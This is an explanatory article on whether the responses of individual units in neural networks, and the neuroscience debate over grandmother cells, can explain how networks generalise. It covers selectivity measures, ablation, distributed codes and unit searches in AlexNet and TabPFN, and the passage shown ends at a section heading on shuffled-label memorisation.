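# Can neural-network generalisation be understood from what individual units respond to?

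## What a unit responds to, and what it means to generalise

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through layers of small computing elements called neurons or units. A training procedure runs the network on many examples and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are right. Because nobody writes the rules the network follows, the trained network works without anyone knowing quite how. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out, and one of its oldest methods is to pick a single unit and study what makes it active.

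The practice of studying units by what they respond to comes from neuroscience, where physiologists had long recorded from single brain cells while presenting one stimulus after another (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*). Researchers using the same approach on artificial networks have found units that respond to snow, to heads or to fur. A network is useful only to the extent that it can handle inputs that were not in its training data, and its behaviour on those inputs is its generalisation. Researchers disagree about whether the responses of units explain that behaviour, partly because they use the word "generalisation" to mean different things.

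### Units, activations and directions

A unit receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which the previous layer supplies 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the unit's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or about 0.67. The function in this example, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so this unit outputs 0.67, while a neighbouring unit whose sum is −3.02 outputs 0. This output is called the unit's activation, and it is computed anew for each input using the same weights, which are fixed after training.

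In convolutional networks, a common design for images, it is less clear what counts as one unit. The network slides a small filter across the image and computes an activation at each position, so each filter produces a grid of activations (a feature map, or channel), while an ordinary unit produces just one. Some researchers reserve the word "neuron" for a single position in the grid. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, count the whole map as one unit and average over its positions when they need one number per image.

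One can also read several units together. If three units in a layer have activations of 0.67, 1.57 and 0, weighting them by 1, −1 and 0 and adding the results gives −0.90, which measures how far the first unit exceeds the second. Such a weighted combination is called a direction. A single unit is the special case where its own weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Directions matter because training only reduces the network's errors, and a property of the input can be just as useful to later layers when a combination of units represents it as when a single unit does. Someone who inspects the units one at a time may then miss that property.

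### Finding what makes a unit active

The most direct way to find what a unit responds to is to run a large data set through the network, record the unit's activation on every input, and look at the inputs with the highest activations. If the top fifty photographs all contain beds, the researcher records "beds" as the unit's description. The method takes little effort and is very widely used. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways in which it goes wrong. People tend to see concepts that they already have. Plausible descriptions also turn up for arbitrarily chosen directions in activation space, so a plausible description is poor evidence that the unit is a real building block of the computation. The descriptions also depend heavily on the data set. Human annotators who described directions in BERT, a language model, gave very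 different meanings to the same direction when the examples came from different data sets. A simpler problem is that the top fifty inputs give little information about the thousands on which the unit was half active.

Instead of searching for such an input, one can construct it. Dumitru Erhan proposed this in 2009, as Feucht and Bau recount. If $h(x)$ is the unit's activation on input $x$, the aim is to find

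$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h(x)$$

where the condition $\|x\|=\rho$ fixes the overall size of the input, so that the procedure cannot succeed merely by turning up the contrast. It begins with a random image, works out for every pixel which small change would raise the activation, makes those changes, and repeats. On a network trained to read handwritten digits, units in early layers came out as lines and curves in particular positions, and units in late layers as entire digits.

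The input that activates a unit most strongly can still look unlike the inputs that usually activate it. Leavitt and Morcos repeat Huszár's example of a unit that responds to random noise. Its "optimal" input may be a plain grey square, although the images that activate it in practice look like television static. This is because grey is the average of all noise images, but in a space with many dimensions nearly all of those images lie far from the average, in a thin shell at a constant distance from it.

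A third approach uses a repeatable score instead of a researcher's visual judgement. Network Dissection, which Bau and others developed for image networks, finds the regions of each image where a unit's activation is in the top 1 per cent of its range of responses. A separate program marks where a given concept, such as "bed" or "snow", appears in the same images. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. If the unit's regions cover 100 pixels, the bed covers 150 and they share 75, the score is 75/175, or 0.43. But the method can only return concepts from a list chosen in advance, so a unit that responds to something else will get a low score or a misleading label.

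The class selectivity index does without concepts altogether and uses the classes that the network is learning to tell apart. Morcos and colleagues compute the unit's mean activation for each class, take the highest of these means, $\mu_{max}$, and the mean over all the other classes, $\mu_{-max}$, and define

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

For a unit with a mean activation of 0.9 on beds and 0.1 elsewhere, this gives (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. A unit equally active for every class scores 0, and a unit active for only one class scores 1.

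Units that respond differently can have the same index. Suppose there are ten classes, and a unit averages 0.9 on beds, 0.9 on sofas and 0 on the other eight. The mean over the nine classes other than beds is again 0.1, so the index is again 0.8, but "beds" is now the wrong description. A unit with means of 0.009 and 0.001 also scores 0.8, although its signal is a hundred times weaker. Low scores are ambiguous too. Morcos and colleagues note that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low index, so they repeat their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much the activation reveals about the class, whichever class it is. A unit that responds to curved edges would also score low, because it would be active for cups, wheels and faces alike, even though what it responds to can be described precisely. Morcos and colleagues did not measure selectivity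 for features of that kind, and they leave open whether their findings extend to it.

There is more than one selectivity index. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) calculates its index from the labels of the images that activate a unit most, giving more weight to stronger activations. If the hundred images that activate a unit most were all beds, but its average activation was nearly the same for every class, the unit would count as highly selective on this index and hardly selective on the one above.

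### Removing a unit

The observations so far show when a unit is active, but not whether anything in the network depends on it. To find out, researchers use ablation, which means fixing the unit's activation at a constant, usually zero, whatever the input, and measuring how much worse the network performs. Feucht and Bau report that fixing a single "snow" unit at zero in one scene classifier lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 per cent. This drop is much better evidence that the network depends on the unit than a set of snowy pictures that activate it.

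The best-known problem with ablation is redundancy. If two units carry the same information about snow and later layers can use either, removing one barely affects the network's performance. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Selectivity considered harmful* that an experimenter who removes units one at a time could therefore conclude that the network doesn't use information about snow. This seems to happen in practice. When Amjad and colleagues removed units one at a time, the selective ones looked no more important than the rest, but when they removed many units together, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial.

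The other problem with ablation is choosing the constant at which to fix the unit, which is zero by convention. In networks trained to classify small photographs, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did clearly more damage than fixing them at zero, although one might expect it to do less. The measured damage therefore depends partly on the value the experimenter chooses. If the unit would rarely take that value by itself, later layers receive a combination of numbers unlike any that occurred in training, and accuracy may drop more because of this unfamiliar input than because information is missing. Whatever the constant, ablation also cannot show whether a network that never had such a unit would have done just as well, because training shaped the rest of the network around the unit.

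### Three things that "understanding generalisation" can mean

Generalisation can mean doing well on new samples of the kind a network was trained on, such as new photographs of the same ten classes from the same source. Researchers can measure this by testing the network on photographs held back from training, without looking at its units. Units become useful to study when labelled examples are too scarce to hold back, or when researchers want to know why one network does better on the test than another. They gather statistical evidence by training many networks, measuring some property of their units, and checking whether it correlates with accuracy on the held-back data. The property need not mean anything to a human. Morcos and colleagues study generalisation in this sense, and note that a test set with a different but overlapping distribution would be more demanding.

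Even a perfect score on that test can leave it unclear which rule a network has learned. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to judge strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like "(())", or had neither property. A network could therefore get everything right by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99 per cent on held-back strings of the same kind. The researchers then tried strings such as "())(", which has two brackets of each sort but closes one that was never opened. Some networks accepted nearly all of these, as the counting rule requires, and others rejected most of them. The held-back strings could not have revealed this difference, because both rules give the same answers on them.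 Telling the rules apart takes either inputs on which they disagree or an analysis of the network's internals that can distinguish counting from checking nesting.

Knowing the rule a network follows on familiar inputs is not always enough to predict what it will do on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that the training data did not contain. In the bracket experiment, a small group of single-layer networks judged the new strings by their first symbol alone, accepting those that began with an opening bracket. They cannot have been doing this on familiar strings, since the shortcut gets half of the invalid ones wrong. So a researcher who had correctly worked out how these networks treated familiar strings would have made the wrong prediction for the new ones. Answering the question of how a network will generalise means making a prediction from familiar inputs only and then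 checking it on out-of-distribution ones.

Li and colleagues made predictions of that kind about attention heads, which are larger components than units and determine how much each position in a string contributes to the calculation at another position. Some heads picked out the places where closing brackets outnumbered the opening ones so far. Networks with a head that did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. Yet when the researchers forced the heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of head followed the rule better than before, so that type had been interfering with the rule even though its presence predicted it. The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but substantially changed behaviour on new ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suspect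 that backup mechanisms compensate for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on other inputs, which would be a worse form of the redundancy problem.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on the other side of that argument. Huang and colleagues identified the internal features that causally contribute to a language model's correct answers on familiar inputs, then used them to predict whether its answers on shifted inputs would be correct. They tested this on five tasks, and Li and colleagues report that the causal features predicted errors better than features that were merely present. The two results don't directly conflict, because Huang and colleagues were predicting whether particular answers would be right, while Li and colleagues were predicting which rule a whole network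 would follow. Still, an ablation result on familiar inputs may not carry over to new ones.

### The inputs that nobody tried

Any attempt to explain generalisation from unit responses has to extrapolate, because researchers observe those responses on chosen inputs, while generalisation concerns inputs that nobody has tried.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical network that translates English into Spanish, in which one unit controls whether the masculine article "el" appears. In the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the unit could be responding to doctors or to men. The top-activating inputs, the overlap scores and the selectivity index will support both descriptions equally, because both pick out the same sentences. Ablation does not help either, since fixing the unit at zero would remove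 "el" whichever description is true. Telling them apart requires a kind of sentence missing from the training data, such as one about a female doctor. If the unit responds to doctors, the network will give her the masculine article, and it is biased. If the unit responds to men, the network need not be biased.

Trying that sentence narrows the gap but does not close it, because somebody had to think of the female doctor first. Sharkey and colleagues argue more generally that a finite set of tests cannot fully capture behaviour that appears only in unforeseen circumstances. They recommend treating a description as a hypothesis and judging it by whether it predicts activations on further inputs and the effects of further interventions. Some descriptions fail this check. Among the attention heads that Li and colleagues studied, a quarter of one type attended, on the new strings, to the opposite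 positions from those their description would have predicted.

Even a description that held on every input would cover only one unit, while generalisation is something the whole network does. Leavitt and Morcos point out that people who reason from the unit to the network assume, without saying so, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the network's behaviour and that it is typical of the network. Both assumptions need separate evidence.

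### Local and distributed representation

How much those assumptions matter depends on how the network spreads its information over its units. In a local representation, each item has its own unit, so three units can represent three items, and describing a unit describes an item. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Three units that are each either on or off can form eight patterns, and knowing that the first unit is on still leaves four possible. According to an old argument, distributed representations are also what allows a network to generalise to new items.

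A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, such as beds and bicycles. No single phrase fully describes it, and if beds activate it more strongly, the fifty images that activate it most may include no bicycles. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by using directions that overlap.

The selectivity index does not reliably show which type of code a network uses, as the bed-and-sofa unit and the curve unit illustrate, although the 2017 paper on indexing selectivity links high values to a local code and low values to a distributed one. Leavitt and Morcos suggest a more direct test, which compares how much accuracy on round objects falls after two separate interventions. The first removes the units that are selective for curves. The second sets to zero a direction that represents curves but does not line up with any one unit.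 If accuracy falls more after the second, the network relies more on the distributed code.

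## The grandmother cell objection and distributed representations

A grandmother cell is a unit that responds only to one specific thing, such as one's own grandmother. If a network consisted entirely of such units, a list of what each one responds to would cover everything the network can recognise. Hardly anyone believes that brains or trained networks are like that, and "grandmother cell" has become a stock objection to explaining either of them by what single cells respond to. The objection combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that no such cells exist, and the second is that they exist but contribute nothing to recognition. The third, which matters most for generalisation, is that even if such cells exist and contribute to recognition, they might not explain how anyone recognises a case they have never met before.

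### Where the idea came from

The term "grandmother cell" comes from a joke that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT in the late 1960s, which Gross recounts in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (2002). In the joke, a surgeon in the Urals finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether alive, stuffed, photographed or caricatured. He removes them all from Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still understands what a mother is, but all he remembers of his own is a red dress that used to walk around the house. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

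Unknown to Lettvin, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already seriously proposed much the same thing. In a 1967 book he predicted "gnostic" neurons, each responding to one complex stimulus such as a face or a hand, and expected different kinds to be in different areas of the cortex. A few years later Gross and his colleagues found neurons that fired selectively to hands and faces in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Horace Barlow's 1972 paper on a "neuron doctrine" for perception took a middle position. He thought one cell could not represent everything about a percept, and proposed that a small number of "cardinal" cells did so together. Interest revived in 2005, when Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer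 Aniston.

### Whether such cells exist

An experimenter can test a neuron with only so many pictures, so no recording can establish that the neuron responds to only one thing. *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (Plaut and McClelland, 2010) discusses a study of 850 neurons and 27 faces, in which one neuron responded strongly to a single face and weakly to another. That neuron might also have responded to untested faces, or it might have been responding to a feature that only one of the 27 faces had.

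They also cite an estimate by Quian Quiroga and colleagues that a familiar object activates about two in every 1,000 neurons in the region that contains the Aniston neurons. The region has about a billion neurons, so each object activates some two million, and each neuron probably responds to between 50 and 150 different objects. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who had argued in 2009 that his colleagues dismissed grandmother cells too quickly, suggested that those 50 to 150 stimuli might all represent the same person. Plaut and McClelland reply that, according to the estimate, a neuron responds to at least 0.2 per cent of all distinct stimuli. If that 0.2 per cent were a single thing, a person could recognise at most 500 things, which is far too few.

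Gross notes that even the most selective face cells usually fire weakly to other faces. This counts against cells that respond to exactly one thing, but Bowers defends a weaker claim. *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* defines a grandmother cell as one that responds most strongly to one familiar category and may respond less strongly to similar ones. On this definition, the brain identifies the category when the cell's firing passes a threshold, so weak firing to other faces is not evidence against grandmother cells.

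However, the weaker definition makes recordings harder to interpret. Plaut and McClelland point to a model of reading that has one unit for each word, in which "blur" strongly activates its own unit and partly activates the unit for "blue". Someone who recorded only the activity would see several units active for each word and each unit active for several words, as in a distributed representation. Recordings of brains therefore can't clearly settle whether grandmother cells exist, since nobody can confirm one under the strict definition and it is difficult to rule them out under the weaker one.

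### Whether they do any work

Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that very selective neurons exist but doubt that they matter. They imagine a machine that uses a neural network to choose between pie, salad, noodles and steak for a customer, based on measurements such as blood sugar and weight. The network has one extra output that only controls a lamp, which turns red for pie and green for salad. The lamp's colour perfectly predicts the meal, but disconnecting the lamp would not change which meal the machine chooses.

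Their main evidence is an analysis by Thomas, Van Hulle and Vogels (2001), in *Encoding of categories by noncategory-specific neurons in the inferior temporal cortex*. It used recordings from 219 neurons in a macaque, made while the animal sorted pictures into trees and non-trees. The researchers gave the firing counts to a self-organising map, a program that groups similar data without using labels, and its output let them tell with about 83 per cent accuracy whether the animal had seen a tree. Leaving out the 57 neurons that responded only to trees or only to non-trees made no significant difference, but leaving out 49 neurons that responded to both categories and favoured one made the results much worse.

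Thomas and French suggest that the selective neurons contributed little because each responded to too few pictures. The selective neurons averaged 0.15 on an index of the share of pictures to which a neuron responds, compared with 0.37 for all the recorded neurons, and no selective neuron responded to every picture in its category. Most of the "tree" neurons would therefore have been silent for many pictures of trees, whereas each broadly tuned neuron gave a little evidence about the category of nearly every picture.

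However, the researchers removed these neurons only from an analysis. The result shows that the other neurons carry enough information to sort the pictures, but the monkey may still use the selective ones. The 57 neurons also do not fit the definition that Bowers defends, since a tree cell in his sense would have to pass its threshold in response to trees in general.

Thomas and French also cite evidence from patients with brain damage. If recognising one person depended entirely on a few cells, some brain injuries should leave a patient unable to recognise that person but still able to recognise everyone else. They know of no such case. A review of 79 case studies found losses of broad categories, such as animals or fruit and vegetables, but never of one familiar thing. Strokes and head injuries usually destroy too much tissue for the absence of such cases to prove much, but Thomas and French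 argue that early Alzheimer's disease does more local damage and should sometimes cause a loss this specific.

Even so, the absence of such patients counts against only one arrangement, in which everything the brain knows about grandmother has to pass through the grandmother cells. The cells might instead have no effect on the output, like the lamp, or they might feed the output alongside many broadly tuned cells. Thomas and French think this last arrangement is the most likely. Removing the selective cells would then change little, because the other cells already activate the output fully. The same redundancy complicates ablation in artificial networks, and it means that a small effect wouldn't show that the selective cells contribute nothing.

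### How overlapping patterns generalise

The complaint about new cases draws on an argument in *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986). Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. In a local representation, learning this fact changes the chimpanzee unit's connections but not the gorilla unit's. In a distributed representation, it changes the connections of every active unit in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares some of those units, so part of what was learned carries over to gorillas without any further mechanism.

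A small calculation shows how much carries over. Take an output that is a plain weighted sum, with no further function applied. If $x$ is the list of activations for an item and $w$ the list of weights, the output is $w \cdot x$. All weights start at zero. The network now learns to give the output $t$ for item $A$, using the standard rule that changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error and to the activation of its unit:

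$$\Delta w = \eta\,(t - w \cdot A)\,A$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Every change is a multiple of $A$, so the weights are always some multiple $cA$. Learning stops when the output is right, that is, when $c\,(A \cdot A) = t$. Writing $|A|^2$ for $A \cdot A$, this gives $c = t/|A|^2$, and the output for an item $B$ that the network has never been taught is

$$w \cdot B = \frac{t\,(A \cdot B)}{|A|^2}$$

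The term $A \cdot B$ measures how much the two patterns overlap. With $A = (1,1,0)$, $B = (1,0,1)$ and $t = 1$, the overlap is 1 and $|A|^2$ is 2. The weights end up at (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output for $B$ is 0.5. With one unit per item, $A = (1,0)$ and $B = (0,1)$, so the overlap and the output for $B$ are both 0, however long the network trains on $A$.

The same rule reproduces a subtler prediction. Hinton and colleagues observe that someone who then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions will lower their estimate for gorillas, though perhaps not all the way. They expect a network to do the same if all apes share one part of their pattern and differ in the rest. In the simplest version, one unit is active for every ape and each species also has its own unit. After the network learns only that chimpanzees like onions (1), its output for gorillas is 0.5. If it instead learns from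 chimpanzees (1) and gibbons (0) together, again starting from zero weights, the output is 0.33, and adding orangutans (0) lowers it to 0.25. If all three species had liked onions, it would have been 0.75.

Every unit in this example has an obvious description, such as "ape" or "chimpanzee only", and the "ape" unit is why the network extends what it learns about chimpanzees to gorillas. So the argument is against giving each item its own unit, not against describing units.

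Hinton and colleagues add that narrowly tuned units can be wasteful. If each of $n$ units covers a zone of radius $r$ in a space of $k$ dimensions, the active units together locate a point with precision proportional to $n r^{k-1}$. For an edge described by six numbers, such as its position and orientation, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as precise, even though each unit alone narrows the input down less. This works only if few features are present at once, because when zones contain several features each, the combinations of active units become ambiguous.

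Overlap can also produce the wrong generalisation. In a toy language of Hinton and colleagues, "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. Suppose a network has one input unit for each letter in each position, and its output must be high for words and low for everything else. Together the two words use the same units as the two non-words, so a weighted sum gives both pairs the same total, and no choice of weights can make the output high for both words and low for both non-words. *Learning Internal Representations* (1986) explains that a network without intermediate units fails whenever the similarities among inputs don't match the similarities among the outputs they need. Intermediate units help by giving the items new patterns with different overlaps, and a network that learns its own patterns is in effect learning which items to generalise between.

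A local representation can also give new items an output above 0. Its defenders can let activation spread between units, so that thinking of gorillas half-activates the chimpanzee unit and the output for gorillas is again 0.5. Hinton and colleagues concede that such a scheme is hard to distinguish clearly from a distributed one. Both generalise because similar items activate some of the same units.

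### Rotating the code

The formula depends on the patterns only through $A \cdot B$ and $|A|^2$, and these quantities do not depend on which units carry the activity. A rotation turns all patterns together around the origin and keeps their lengths and the angles between them. Written as a matrix $R$, it satisfies $R^{T}R = I$, where $I$ is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Therefore

$$(RA)\cdot(RB) = A^{T}R^{T}R\,B = A \cdot B$$

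and in the same way $|RA|^2 = |A|^2$. A network that learns from the rotated patterns gives exactly the same output for $B$ as before. Its units, however, respond quite differently. One possible rotation places $A$ entirely on the first unit:

| Pattern | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, original | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $B$, original | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $A$, rotated | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| $B$, rotated | 0.71 | 1.22 | 0 |

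Unit 1 used to respond equally to both items and now responds more strongly to $A$. Unit 2 responded only to $A$ and now responds only to $B$. Unit 3 responded only to $B$ and now responds to neither. The learned weights are now (0.71, 0, 0), and the output for $B$ is 0.71 × 0.71, which is 0.5 as before. A researcher who described the units in both versions would write two incompatible accounts, even though the networks generalise identically.

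Rotating the local code $A = (1,0)$, $B = (0,1)$ by 45 degrees gives $A = (0.71, 0.71)$ and $B = (-0.71, 0.71)$. Both units now take part in both items, so the code looks distributed, but the overlap is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 and nothing learned about one item carries over to the other. Spreading items over many units is therefore not enough to make a network generalise. Hinton and colleagues note that patterns with no overlap prevent interference between items but also eliminate generalisation.

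Plaut and McClelland hold a related view of brains. They want a model to represent things as similar when the brain does, and they think it matters less whether anyone can interpret the individual neurons.

### Where the unit axes matter

The rotation argument holds because the output in the example is a plain weighted sum. In a real network, most units also pass their weighted sum through a function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into 0. Because this function is applied to each unit separately, the axes of the space, which correspond to single units, differ from all other directions.

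If the local code's two patterns pass through ReLU before they reach the output, they don't change, because they contain no negative values, and teaching $A$ still has no effect on $B$. If they are first rotated by 45 degrees, ReLU leaves $A$ at (0.71, 0.71) but changes $B$ from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71). The overlap is now 0.5 and $|A|^2$ is 1, so after teaching $A$, the output for $B$ is 0.5 instead of 0. The rotation changes how the network generalises because rotating and then applying ReLU does not, in general, give the same result as applying ReLU and then rotating.

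Some training procedures also single out the unit axes. For example, if training penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, rotating the code can change the penalty without changing the outputs.

A network that represents a property on a single unit can cut off weak evidence for that property without affecting others, whereas a cut-off on a mixed unit affects several properties at once. Training may therefore favour aligning properties with units, but this isn't guaranteed. Unit descriptions need not be arbitrary, because not every rotation would do equally well, but the fact that a network is built out of units doesn't make those descriptions meaningful either. We have to examine trained networks to find out which properties end up on units.

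### The toast and the tulip

The complaint about new cases is central to Plaut and McClelland's reply to Bowers. Their example is a slice of toast that they imagine Bowers eating on the morning of 28 February 2009. He had never encountered that slice before, so he can't have recognised it from anything he had learned about that particular slice. Much of what people recognise is also new to them, such as cars on the road and dogs in the park.

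A local theory therefore needs units for classes of things, such as toast in general, and the theorist has to choose the classes. Toast varies in the type of bread, how it was toasted, and whether it has butter or Marmite on it. However finely the theorist divides the classes, some unit will respond identically to things whose differences matter in some situation. The theorist could instead give every remembered slice its own unit and let a new slice activate the units for all similar slices. But recognition would then depend on many units together, and Plaut and McClelland no longer count that as a local theory.

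Bowers replied in 2010 that the theory had only ever been about familiar categories. On this account, which Bowers repeats in his later piece, McClelland needs a cell for one particular tulip on his dining table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise, a general tulip cell is enough, and it identifies the flower when its activity passes a threshold. The tulip's vividness may come from the particular set of cells active at all levels of the visual system.

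Bowers gives the same answer to a 2017 experiment by Chang and Tsao. They found that monkeys represented human faces through about 200 neurons, each of which responded to one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space", and concluded that single cells do not code for individual faces. Bowers objects that the monkeys did not know these people, so nobody should have expected them to have a cell for each.

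This answer deals well with the objection that there are too few neurons. It is less useful for explaining generalisation to new cases, because it doesn't explain why a tulip that McClelland has never seen pushes the tulip cell over its threshold. That depends on the cell's incoming connections and on how far the new tulip's pattern in earlier layers overlaps with the patterns of tulips he has seen. Labelling the cell "tulips" therefore describes the network's generalisation across tulips, but the explanation lies in the earlier layers. Bowers's account of what makes one tulip look different from another also relies on a pattern over many cells.

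The tulip cell can still matter. Plaut and McClelland say that if the unit for "time" were removed from the reading model, which has one unit per word, the model would no longer recognise "time" as a word. They distinguish how many units are active from where the network stores its knowledge, which is in the connections. In the reading model, the knowledge that these four letters form a word is stored in the connections of a single unit.

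They also reject the idea, which they attribute to Bowers, that their approach requires units to respond to many unrelated things. In their view, how selective units become depends on the task. Learning tends to make many units active at once when similar inputs need similar outputs, which helps generalisation. When similar inputs need different outputs, as with words and faces, learning makes fewer units active, which avoids interference. If so, artificial networks trained on different tasks should differ in how selective their units are.

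### Searches in artificial networks

Artificial networks avoid some of the difficulties of recording from brains, because a researcher can present every training input and record every unit's response. Bowers and colleagues did this in papers from 2014 and 2016, using small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, that they had designed to model human short-term memory. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports that many of the units were completely selective for one letter or word. For example, every word containing the letter "j" activated one unit more than any word without it did.

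These units appeared when the network learned to recall a series of words, but not when it learned letters or words one at a time. Bowers and colleagues explain this by what they call the superposition catastrophe. A network that keeps several items in memory at once has to add up their patterns, and different sets of items can have the same sum. The patterns (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1) add up to (1,1,1,1), but so do (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1), so the network couldn't tell which pair it was remembering. With one unit per item, each set of items activates a different set of units. (This is a different problem from the superposition of features along overlapping directions.)

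If this explanation is right, a selective unit reflects what the task requires, and the network gives up some of the generalisation that overlapping representations allow in return for keeping items distinct. But Gale and colleagues, who include Bowers, point out that the recurrent networks were very small, so size may account for part of the difference from other networks.

Gale and colleagues ran their own search on AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012 that assigns photographs to 1,000 classes. They used the 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly, out of about 1.3 million in its training set. They recorded 233 units in the last convolutional layer, 2,738 in the next layer and 2,239 in the one after that. No unit was a grandmother cell in the sense used for the recurrent networks, which requires every member of a class to activate the unit more strongly than any non-member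 does.

Yet some measures suggested very high selectivity. In the last of the three layers, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a class selectivity index above 0.9. Only 14 units in that layer had a precision above 0.9, where precision is the share of the 60 most strongly activating photographs that belong to one class. The disagreement is clearest in a single unit that responds to monarch butterflies:

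| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Monarchs among the 60 photographs that activate the unit most | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity index | Average activation on monarchs and on all other photographs | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | Monarchs above, and other photographs below, the best threshold | 0.82 |
| Recall in the top 60 | Monarchs in the top 60 and all 1,241 monarchs | 0.05 |

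Monarchs make up 59 of the 60 photographs that activate this unit most, so anyone looking at those photographs would call it a monarch unit. But the other 1,182 monarchs activate it less, and 72 of them do not activate it at all. The selectivity index is high mainly because most other photographs leave the unit at exactly zero. Its average activation is 39.2 on monarchs and, as the index of 0.92 implies, only about 1.6 on everything else. Lowering the threshold to catch more monarchs also lets in other photographs, which outnumber the monarchs by nearly 600 to 1.

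A unit can score high on informedness for a category even when most of the photographs that activate it above the threshold show something else. For monarch butterflies, informedness is the share of monarch photographs above the threshold plus the share of other photographs below it, minus 1. The best unit in the study scored 0.91 for monarchs. A unit with that score could have as many as 9 per cent of the other photographs above its threshold, or some 65,000 pictures against at most 1,241 of monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that over 99 per cent of the photographs above the threshold were not of monarchs, although a score of 0.91 allows at most about 98 per cent.

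They also tested images constructed to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Five or six people judged whether the images in each of 3,299 panels had an object in common. In the last convolutional layer, at least 80 per cent of the judges saw a shared object for only 4.3 per cent of units, and in the layer after it for 3.1 per cent. For the output units, which have one class each by design, the figure was 59.3 per cent. When judges agreed on an object for a hidden unit, that object often had little to do with what the other measures indicated. For example, judges described the images for one unit as dogs, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

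Gale and colleagues then looked at three units, from two other classifiers, that Network Dissection's overlap score had ranked as the best "bus" units. Their precision was 0, 0.27 and 0.53. Precision can understate how well a unit detects buses, which weakens this evidence against the "bus" description. Each photograph has a single class label, so a bus unit's response to a street scene with a bus in the background counts as an error, although Network Dissection would credit the unit for finding the bus.

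Gale and colleagues conclude that the monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other photographs. None of the measures identifies this feature. If they are right, "monarch butterfly" would be a poor predictor of the unit's activity on new pictures that show a monarch without the feature, or the feature without a monarch.

In a more recent search, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) used different data and measures to study TabPFN, a pre-trained model that makes predictions from tables. They gave it records of emergency department visits, each with 64 entries such as heart rate and medical history, and had it predict four outcomes, including admission to hospital and transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. For possible concepts, they used the patients' diagnostic codes, which form 24 broad groups at the highest level.

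For each concept, they ranked all 2,304 units (192 in each of 12 layers) by the mutual information between the unit's activation and the concept. A unit's "surprisal" for a concept is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the fraction of units with at least as much mutual information as that unit. The top-ranked unit has a surprisal of 7.74, the natural logarithm of 2,304. A unit's selectivity for a concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts, so a selectivity of 1 means that the unit stands out for that concept alone.

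Most units were not especially selective for any code. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a last-layer unit's response to the code for congenital malformations when the model was predicting transfer to intensive care. For hospital admission, the best compromise between the two measures was a unit with a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents. Both results were statistically significant, but the results for the best units for the other two outcomes were not. Knauer and Rodner conclude that moderately selective units can emerge without anyone designing them, and state that they found no grandmother cells.

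Even the moderate scores need careful interpretation. The unit most selective for malformations has a surprisal of 6.13, which ranks it fifth out of 2,304, so four other units carry more information about malformations. The three entries most informative about its activation in patients with malformations were earlier intensive care admissions, heart rate and an underactive thyroid, none of which is specific to malformations. Selectivity also depends on the list of concepts, and a shorter list tends to give higher scores. Knauer and Rodner measured associations and did not remove any units, so the malformation unit's activity could be associated with malformations without affecting the network's output.

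## Networks that memorise shuffled labels

Researchers can use ablation to compare networks that generalise with networks that don't, by removing units from each and measuring which lose more accuracy. For a fair comparison, the networks should have the same design and size and be trained on the same images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016) found a way to produce such networks by changing only the labels.

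### Labels that a network can only memorise

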